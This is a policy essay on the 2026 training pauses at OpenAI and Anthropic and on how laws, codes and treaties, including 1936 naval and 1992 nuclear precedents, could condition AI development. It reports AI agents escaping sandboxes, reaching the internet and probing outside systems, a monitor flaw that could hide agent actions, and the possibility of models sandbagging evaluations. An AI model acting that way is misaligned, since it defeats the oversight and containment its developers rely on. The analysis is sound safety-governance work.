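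IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the two assumptions in OpenAI's safety case, that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first was false, but the second seems to have held in this instance. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report on the Beijing news site Qianlong.

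OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Qianlong reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer services continued as normal. OpenAI decided that it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red teaming of the system. It abandoned the affected run permanently, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. It planned a new run with more measures to keep the model on its assigned task.

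OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It had set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI concluded agents had no easy way to get online without its monitors noticing.

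The company had therefore done what it said it would, but its second condition required only more testing and set no passing result. The new finding is also weaker than the assumption it replaced. The old safety case assumed that the model could not reach the internet at all, while the new finding does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit or that the monitors would notice, so it relies more on monitoring.

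Outside evidence about the monitoring was mixed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

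The pause is usually said to have lasted 11 days, from the incident on 20 September until OpenAI resumed on 1 October. OpenAI extended the pause to its other frontier models after the incident and announced the extension on 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted as little as six days. The company did not disclose that it had resumed until 23 October, 22 days later. A rival that had decided to pause for as long as OpenAI did could therefore have kept its own training on hold for three weeks longer than it intended.

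### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

This decision looks more like the use of an ordinary safety condition than OpenAI's other decisions do. The company tested a model before release, disliked the result and did not release it. It gave up sales, at least for a while, but kept the model and whatever it had learned from training it. A developer loses less of its technical lead by shelving a release than by stopping a training run, because its researchers can keep studying the model and planning the next one.

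### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on later ones. Smaller-scale research continued, and customers could still use the models Anthropic had already released.

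Anthropic said it was acting early to meet a higher standard, and Mathur reports that no safety or security incident, or credible concern that one had occurred, prompted the delay. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring projects, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Before using significant new algorithms in training, it was also checking whether they would make models harder to monitor.

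The three restrictions end in different ways. Pre-training has a planned start date, though "at least six weeks" allows a longer wait. The release pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That goal doesn't set a test that a model could pass or fail. The 14-day wait gives staff time to find problems, but it isn't a safety condition, because it ends automatically without anyone having to show anything.

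The wait is also short by Amodei's own standard. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop its successor, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after becoming a public company. Its valuation reached $2 trillion on the first day of trading and later settled at around $1.3 trillion. Amodei acknowledged "costly delays", so the company was willing to give new shareholders bad news. Announcing the delay before the listing would have tested its resolve more, because it could have lowered the share price.

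| Decision | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming | Closest written provision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, for two weeks; the largest run, until 28 August | Smaller runs, evaluations and customer products | New security standards; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Critical threshold, and a general commitment to slow or stop |
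| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | ChatGPT and services for developers | Confirm the fix and do more red teaming | The safety case, whose assumption had failed |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A public release planned for October | Use of models already released | Presumably, reliable behaviour within its authority | Safeguards required before deployment |
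| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of the next model, general release of new frontier models, and use of a new model in research for 14 days | Smaller research and models already released | January at the earliest; safety measures that keep up; 14 days | Statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing |

### What rivals were doing

Like OpenAI, Anthropic slowed down in the summer. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, it disclosed three cases in which its models had reached real systems outside their test environments. Qianlong reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. OpenAI didn't mention any of this in its August post as a reason for its own pause, but both companies seem to have been reacting to similar accidents.

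Google kept releasing models throughout the autumn. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon at about the time OpenAI resumed training, and Gemini 4 Neon less than two weeks before Anthropic announced its delay. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* says Neon became available to developers and paying subscribers on the day of the announcement. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* puts the release at around 19 November and notes that Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks.

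Google's release of Neon shows that a competitor near the frontier was still selling new models when Anthropic stopped releasing its own. But it is weak evidence that Google was racing recklessly. Google says Neon ranks third on a general intelligence index, just behind larger and slower models, and keeps the same protections against severe misuse as Carbon, the Gemini 4 model for the hardest tasks. The firm that runs the index described Neon's gain over Carbon as small.

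Anthropic had also been competing hard until shortly before its announcement, having released its record-setting model, Claude Fable 5.2, about three weeks earlier. A company that has just released the best-scoring model can wait more easily than one that has fallen behind.

### How far the written clauses explain the decisions

Neither company justified any of these decisions with a rival condition. OpenAI's exception would only have allowed it to weaken safeguards, and would have required it to acknowledge the change publicly. In its posts about the August and September pauses, OpenAI instead announced stricter safeguards and did not claim that its competitors had any.

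Anthropic's policy requires the company to delay when it leads, but Amodei did not attribute the November delay to this requirement. It was hard to say whether the requirement applied, because METR's estimate put Anthropic almost exactly at the threshold for a highly capable model, and its nearest competitors were probably not far behind.

Anthropic delayed voluntarily, so it did not have to settle the matter. The immediate effect on the public was much the same, since the next model's training was still postponed. But the written duty would have required a strong safety argument for as long as Anthropic kept a significant lead. Under the voluntary delay, Anthropic can begin training in January if it is satisfied with its own preparations.

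Safety conditions had more influence on what happened. In August the Critical threshold gave OpenAI a reason to apply its strictest security to Astra before it was sure what Astra could do. By September the company had written down its assumptions about the model, so a single event was enough to show that the argument for continuing had failed. A company without a safety case might have treated the same event as a bug, fixed the filter and carried on, or it might have paused anyway, as companies without any written policy sometimes do after an accident. The evidence that the documents affected the decisions is suggestive at best, and it is stronger for September than for the others.

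### Whether a company can pause alone

Anthropic justified rewriting its policy in February partly by arguing against pausing alone. In June it called for a coordinated slowdown among frontier companies but did not pause on its own, according to The Next Web, and it released Claude Fable 5 four days later. By the end of November it was delaying a model without any promise from OpenAI or Google to do the same. OpenAI had already paused twice without proof that its rivals would follow. Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible to pause alone.

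These cases are much weaker evidence against the claim that a company can't pause alone for long. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted about 25 days in total. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead over the nearest competitor, or between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over a Chinese competitor. At the recent rate of progress, scores on Epoch AI's index rise about 1.6 points in six weeks, and Fable 5.2 was 8 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Alder needed nine months to fix its filters, about six times as long as Anthropic's minimum delay. No company in 2026 tested whether it could survive a delay that long.

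The companies also chose when to stop, what to stop and when to start again, so they could pause when waiting did them relatively little harm. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 ChatGPT plan, Siddiqui reports. A company in that position loses less by pausing training if it can use the idle chips to serve customers, though OpenAI's restrictions on running its best models may have limited how much it could do this.

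Accidents made two of the three training delays easier to justify. After its agents broke into another company, OpenAI would have struggled to defend continuing as before, both to its staff and to regulators. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported in September that this pause was the company's second in three months. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint without an emergency. But it followed months of accidents at both companies, and public alarm about AI had probably made caution better for a company's reputation than it would have been a year earlier.

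All the statements about what companies lost by waiting come from the companies themselves. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" in August and of a "real competitive cost" in September, without giving a figure for either. Knowing how many customers a company lost, or how much later its next model appeared, would help indicate how much longer it could have waited.

### OpenAI's complaint and the critics' replies

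Hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay about limits on superintelligence. It uses the September pause to illustrate OpenAI's complaint that it does not know its rivals' safety standards, and argues that shared standards would stop careful companies from falling behind.

The complaint is fair, since OpenAI could not reliably learn what its competitors were training that month or how well they contained it. But OpenAI contributed to the problem by waiting 22 days to disclose that its own pause had ended. Promptly announcing the start and end of a pause would reveal little about how a model works, and it would give competitors some of the kind of information OpenAI says it lacks about them. OpenAI has also published its perplexity figures, which it considers commercially sensitive.

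According to Diario TI, critics of the essay point out that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Those omissions matter to a careful company deciding whether to wait, because knowing that a competitor has signed the same standard is of limited use if nobody checks whether the competitor is following it.

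Anthropic has been criticized for its reasons as well as its actions. In the November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", while arguing that companies need to slow down. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise about safety. thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident that Anthropic can build AI safely, or that it would notice if it couldn't, and asks for a much better safety case. The promise to stop is a safety condition in outline, but Amodei does not say what evidence would trigger it.

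thezvi would also like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. The answer would show how much of his objection depends on rivals. If he would support it, then the obstacle is a lack of assurance about other companies and countries, which inspections and shared rules could reduce. If he would still refuse because of the benefits he expects from AI, better information about rivals might change how fast Anthropic goes, but it would not lead the company to stop.

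## Putting the conditions into laws and treaties

A law could give companies the assurance that OpenAI and Anthropic lacked in 2026, because it can make every developer it covers wait until the same condition is met. That removes most of the reason to let developers proceed when a rival is close, though a rival the law doesn't cover may still justify doing so.

### When one rule binds every competitor

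Suppose a legislature turns Alder's safety condition into a law that also covers Birch. Birch still reaches the pathogen capability in month six, but its safeguards fail the test, so it has to hold its model back. Alder's new filters pass in month nine, and Alder releases first. Alder has lost no customers to Birch by waiting, and Birch now has a commercial reason to build filters that work.

With the invented figures used earlier, the law cuts the chance of a catastrophe over the first 12 months from about 1.1 percent to 0.01 percent. If Alder has only its own policy, with a rival condition, both companies sell poorly protected models from month six to month nine, at a yearly risk of 2.3 percent. After that, Birch's model keeps the yearly risk at about 2 percent. Under the law, the only such model on sale is Alder's, for three months, at a yearly risk of 0.04 percent.

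That gain depends on Birch obeying. Amodei argues that a single defecting company could put the public at risk even if most others were careful (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But if Birch releases its model illegally, the authorities should stop Birch. If the law instead excused Alder, one offender could end the restriction for everyone, and each company would have a reason to hope that another would break the law first.

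Treaties can't rely on this remedy, because no authority stands above the states that sign them. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state suspend its own obligations under a treaty after another party's serious breach, if the breach radically changes every party's position. Arms limits are a typical case. A state that joins and cheats can therefore free the others from their obligations, much as a state that never joined can.

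A rival outside the rules can be domestic. California's frontier AI law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. If training became three times as efficient in a year, a follower could match a model trained at that threshold with about 3.3 × 10^25 operations and stay outside the law. To prevent this, a legislature would have to keep lowering the threshold or base it on what a model can do.

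Even a law that covers only one country can allow a longer delay. If it bound every American company, the nearest rival outside the law would probably be Chinese. ChinaTalk estimates that gap at nine months, so a clause that ended the delay when the lead fell to three months would allow Alder to wait six months. Alder could expect little or no delay if its nearest rival were American. Chinese companies might also slow down if there were no newer American models to copy. But the American companies, like Alder on its own, could use up their lead only once.

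### Three designs

The simplest law allows dangerous AI development only once safety is shown, regardless of what rivals do. If the law doesn't cover Birch, Alder still has to wait until month nine, and attackers use Birch's model in the meantime. The advantage is that nobody has to estimate Birch's progress, and nobody gains by exaggerating it. This design suits the risk of losing control of AI better than the risk of misuse, because Alder's restraint may protect few people from misuse.

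Adding an exception for outside rivals fixes that problem but can create a larger one. Suppose five companies are covered by the rules, each with a system that carries an independent 2 percent risk of catastrophe, and an outsider releases a system with the same risk. If the exception then lets all five release their systems, the total risk rises from 2 percent to 11.4 percent (1 − 0.98^6). An authority should therefore decide on each company's application separately, taking into account the systems it has already approved. It should also grant the exception only after the outsider has released its system, not because a release is forecast.

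In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They study the capability, build precautions, and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. One developer's failed test therefore tightens everyone's duties. If Cedar finds that its model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, Alder has to stop similar work even if its own model can't do this yet.

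The paper describes four versions. In the first and weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they sign an agreement to pause. In the third, they hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause, which removes much of the companies' risk under competition law.

A joint pause makes it easier for Cedar to be honest, because reporting what it found doesn't put it behind Alder. But it may also tempt a company that is losing to raise a false alarm about its own model to stop its competitors. Honest mistakes could cause pauses too. If five developers each run four tests a year, and each test has a 2 percent chance of wrongly signaling danger, the chance of at least one mistaken pause each year is about one in three (1 − 0.98^20). An independent laboratory could repeat the test within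 a couple of weeks while the pause stayed in force.

The rule for resuming matters just as much. If every company has to wait for the slowest, they all wait nine months for Alder, and Cedar gains nothing by having its safeguards ready in two. If each company may resume when it passes, Cedar starts again seven months before Alder, which rewards preparation and still keeps Alder's unsafe model off the market.

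| Design | Birch is inside | Birch is outside and releases in month six | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety condition only | Both wait for adequate safeguards | Alder waits until month nine | Restraint may achieve little against misuse |
| Exception for outside rivals | Both wait for adequate safeguards | Alder may apply to release in month six | One outsider could free many companies |
| Joint pause after a dangerous finding | Both stop related work and resume when they pass | Alder stays paused unless the rule also has an exception | False alarms stop everyone |

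### What existing laws can stop

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must review their risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law gives no agency the power to approve a model in advance or block one, and the maximum penalty is small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model.

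SB 53 doesn't relax any developer's duties because another developer has been careless. Its definition of catastrophic risk lets a developer disregard information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model", the law's term for a broad general-purpose AI model. Alder could therefore disregard information that is already in a textbook, but not information that is otherwise available only from Birch's model.

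A rival condition could still take legal effect through a company's own framework, because the law requires a company to follow what it publishes. If the framework made an exception for careless rivals, it would be enforceable with that exception included. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for legal purposes. thezvi complains that Anthropic submits one framework for the law and keeps another "for real". OpenAI's legal document applies "relevant parts" of its Preparedness Framework. A court would probably look first at the legal documents, so it might never have to interpret the rival conditions in the companies' voluntary policies. But SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which gives the voluntary policies some legal weight.

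New York nearly enacted a true restriction. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and the amended text, which resembles California's, dropped the prohibition. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It doesn't give the state power to block a model in advance, and it has no rival condition.

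The European Union has the strongest powers of the three. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and ask its provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these requests with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to models on the European market. They don't create a licensing system or give the Commission a clear way to halt a training run in California.

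The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on paper. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This safety condition covers every stage, but the companies define "acceptable" themselves, within the Code's guidelines. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, though the AI Act still applies to it. The Act also covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, so it would apply to Birch once Birch sold there.

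### When a model is "similarly safe or safer"

The Code lets a company compare its new model with another one. If the new model is "similarly safe or safer" with respect to a given risk, the company does not have to bring in the independent outside evaluators it would otherwise need for that risk. It still has to run its own tests and decide whether the risk is acceptable.

The comparison starts from a safe reference model, which should normally have gone through the full assessment and been found to have acceptable risks. The company must also know the reference model well. The Code assumes that a company knows its own models, but to use someone else's, the company needs all the information necessary for the comparison, including the model's parameters.

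The new model then has to meet three requirements. The company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The new model must score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks. The two models must also have no known differences, for example in their safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or take on the full duties.

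This looks like the marginal-risk reasoning in OpenAI's exception, but here a rival's carelessness doesn't help a developer qualify. Alder can't use Birch's unguarded model as the reference, because nobody has found that model's risk acceptable. It can use its own earlier model if the new one is no more capable and has filters that are just as good. The Code therefore uses comparison to avoid repeating work on models that are already safe enough.

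Many similar systems could each pass the comparison and still pose an unacceptable total risk. A model that deliberately underperformed on the quick benchmarks could also look safer than its predecessor and so avoid the outside evaluators most likely to notice this.

### Amodei's proposal for a law

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed broader rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called in June for mandatory testing for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His November essay outlines legislation for companies at or near the frontier.

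Under the proposal, companies would have to assess risks when they begin training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and embedded evaluators would check companies' safety practices. Stanton quotes Amodei as wanting governments to be able to block commercial releases and internal training if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

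Amodei's speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. The responsible agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). His last principle is the closest to a safety condition. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, it would let regulators block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if the models' safeguards did not match their capabilities.

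The waiting period would matter most if AI research became very fast. If each model helped build the next, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, while the 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would allow about 26. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's wait could grow over time. If new generations come only once or twice a year, even a 90-day wait slows progress little, because researchers can keep working with the older model.

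A limit on the number of generations also does not restrict how large each improvement may be. Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast" and thought nothing in the plan would keep progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A company might avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several, each too small to count as "significantly greater". To prevent this, the regulator would have to measure capability against the last model that had completed its wait.

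Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object to judging models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so approval could amount to "safety-washing". This objection is much weaker if the company has to prove its model is safe, because a model whose danger is unknown would then stay off the market. Accounts of the proposal conflict on who would bear the burden of proof, so legislators would have to specify this in a bill.

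Published accounts of the essay mention no exception to account for rivals the law does not cover. Amodei proposes slowing those rivals down. Stanton quotes him recommending export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, blocking China's remote access to data centres, protecting weights and algorithmic secrets better, and acting against distillation. Amodei's September plan also called for coordinating with China on safety, and he welcomes the incident-reporting hotline that Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up.

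These measures don't guarantee that the lead will last. If each new generation delayed American companies by a full 90 days and didn't slow a Chinese competitor, a nine-month lead would be gone after three generations. The real loss per generation would probably be smaller, since companies could continue other research during the wait, but a legislature would still have to decide what to do if the lead ran out. Without an exception, American companies would have to keep waiting. That may well be right when the risk is loss of control, but a government under pressure might repeal the whole law because it offered no option between waiting and repeal.

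*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. thezvi quotes him as saying that obeying the law should not shield a company from liability for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. Liability would give companies a reason to keep improving a safety case after a regulator had accepted it.

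Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with much of the essay but doubted that Anthropic would fight for it. According to Common Dreams, he said the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. This power would come too late for Alder's pathogen model, because the government would need to act as soon as a test showed what the model could do. A stronger bill might not become law either. The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto AI regulation.

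### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Perplexity and other tests would help locate the thresholds. The test for passing the first one would focus on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

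Monitorability is a sensible place to start, because much of the other evidence in a safety case depends on it. If people can't follow what a model does, they can't tell good behaviour from hidden misbehaviour, and they may not know when a safeguard has failed. But a company can pass a monitorability test with a model that is visibly dangerous, so later thresholds would have to cover what the model could do and whether the company could stop it.

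The limits would rise for two reasons. One is growing confidence in methods for safety, security and alignment, which is a safety condition. The other is growth in human capabilities. OpenAI doesn't explain how anyone would measure that growth, and it sells tools meant to make people more capable, so it could argue that its own products entitle it to build stronger ones.

OpenAI wants the standards to allow for different technical approaches, to apply consistently, and to give third parties few chances to misuse them, though it accepts that interpreting them will take judgment. In NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expects monitoring and alignment to limit progress for now, and thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. The proposal doesn't include a procedure for making that decision.

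The two proposals differ most in who decides. Diario TI points out that OpenAI relies on an agreement among companies and gives governments no specific role, whereas Amodei relies on law. This also affects how many rivals are outside the rules, because a law covers companies that would prefer to ignore it, while any company could stay out of OpenAI's agreement by not signing.

OpenAI's essay has no provision for rivals outside the shared standards, which would protect careful companies only if their main competitors joined. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and thinks every frontier company should be willing to promise the same. Taken literally, that promise would bind OpenAI even if a careless rival were about to build superintelligence first. OpenAI already has an exception for careless rivals, which the essay doesn't discuss. The company could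 keep both the promise and the exception only if it never used the exception where human control was at stake.

### Bans with a condition for ending them

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI, were among the signatories.

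These conditions are much harder to meet than a company's safety condition. An excellent safety case from Alder would not be enough, because scientists in general would have to agree and the public would have to want the technology. The public could refuse a system that everyone thought was safe, for example because it would leave people with little to do. OpenAI's proposal also leaves the final limit to society, but it lets companies continue up to each threshold, while the statement would stop them until its conditions were met.

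The statement is only a few lines long and doesn't define "broad" or "strong" or say who would judge. A government could use surveys of researchers and a vote in the legislature to decide whether the conditions are met. Scientists would have to get their evidence about the prohibited systems from weaker models and from theory, so they might not reach a consensus for a very long time. Supporters may accept that delay, since the prohibition puts the burden of proof on those who want to build.

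The statement has no exception for a country that builds superintelligence anyway. A state that thinks any superintelligence would probably escape control has reason to stop a rival's project, and would see building a second system as only adding to the danger. A state that fears the rival would succeed and dominate everyone else will want an exception. So the disagreement about rival conditions is partly about which outcome is more likely.

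In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and would pause other advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. It would be easy to tell when that condition had been met, but weak regulations might be enough to meet it.

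| Rule or proposal | Who could block a system | What would let work continue | Provision for outside rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody in advance | Largely the developer's own framework | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The Commission, on the European market | Risks that the company finds acceptable, subject to the Commission's powers | None |
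| Amodei's proposal | Government regulators | Safeguards that match the model's capability, and a waiting period | No exception in published accounts; export controls and security |
| OpenAI's proposal | Not specified | Sufficient safeguards at each threshold | None |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support | None |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The federal government | Nothing for superintelligence; federal regulations for other advanced AI | None in press accounts |

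None of these has an exception for outside rivals, but older arms-control rules do.

### The escalator clause of 1936

Britain, France and the United States signed the Second London Naval Treaty in March 1936. Japan had walked out of the negotiations that January, so the three countries had to decide from the start how to deal with a powerful navy outside the agreement. They limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, and set two conditions for loosening those limits.

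The condition for guns was simple. If any country that had signed the Washington naval treaty of 1922 failed to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937, the limit would rise to 16 inches. Everyone could see that Japan had not accepted it, and the United States changed the design of its new North Carolina class to carry 16-inch guns. Britain still ended up with less powerful 14-inch guns on its King George V class, because it wanted the ships quickly and could not wait for the deadline before ordering their guns.

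The condition for size, known as the escalator clause, applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a warship above the limits. Each member could then depart from the limits as far as it considered necessary for its national security. Before doing so, it had to tell the other members exactly what it planned and why, and then consult them about keeping the departures small.

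This trigger was much harder to observe. Japan hid its new battleships behind screens during construction. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not exceeding the limits, and it refused. They treated the refusal and the reports they had as sufficient grounds for raising the maximum, and in June they signed a protocol that set it at 45,000 tons. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 for the time being. The outbreak of war in 1939 ended the limits.

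The governments were right that Japan had exceeded the old limit, but they badly underestimated by how much. In November 1937, Japan had started work on the *Yamato*, which would displace more than 60,000 tons and carry 18-inch guns. An AI panel could likewise find correctly that Birch was past a threshold but misjudge how far.

Two features of the clause would be worth copying. A member had to justify its departure and keep it in proportion. The treaty also still restrained the three countries, because they replaced the old limit with a higher one. An AI law could similarly let Alder drop one safeguard that a rival had made pointless and keep the others. The treatment of Japan's refusal is a more doubtful precedent. Treating a rival's silence as proof gives secretive rivals a reason to answer, but it also lets a company justify a release by asking a question it knows its rival won't answer.

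More importantly, the comparison fails because a larger American battleship could help protect the United States from a larger Japanese one, while Alder's pathogen model would do nothing to protect anyone from Birch's. Crews were also unlikely to lose control of their battleships, whereas a second AI system that might escape human control would add to the danger from the first. Battleships took several years to build, so the members had time to respond after they discovered one, but stolen model weights can be running somewhere else within hours.

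### The American nuclear-test law of 1992

Congress passed a clearer trigger in 1992 as part of a spending bill. The law suspended American nuclear tests until July 1993, then allowed up to 15 more, mainly for safety. It prohibited all tests after 30 September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", in which case the prohibition would end.

The United States never carried out the 15 tests. In July 1993 President Clinton extended the suspension for as long as no other country tested. China tested a weapon that October, but he kept the suspension in place. The law's own condition was met in May 1998, when India and then Pakistan carried out nuclear tests. This ended the legal prohibition, but the United States did not resume testing in response.

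The trigger was unusually easy to observe. Seismometers around the world recorded the main Indian and Pakistani underground tests, and both governments announced them because they wanted other countries to know. Some doubt remained because India said it had also set off two very small devices on 13 May, but outside stations detected no signal from them.

The law's trigger was easy to observe, but its response was crude. A single test by any foreign state lifted the prohibition completely, whether or not the test affected American security, and the law had no way to restore the prohibition if that state stopped testing. Requiring a proportionate response, as the naval treaty did, would have improved the law.

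The 1998 tests also show that governments do not always use an exception when they can. The United States had already carried out more than 1,000 tests and was developing other ways to check its weapons, so it lost little by holding back. A new American test would also have made it harder to persuade other countries to stop. An AI company whose rival has just released a comparable model may lose customers every week it waits, so it is much more likely to use the exception.

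AI development also produces nothing like the seismic signal that reveals a nuclear test. The nearest equivalent is the public release of a model, which everyone can see and outsiders can examine. A law could use such a release as its trigger and avoid most disputes about secret progress. But a rival that used a dangerous model only inside its own company would never trigger the law, even if it was using that model to build a stronger one.
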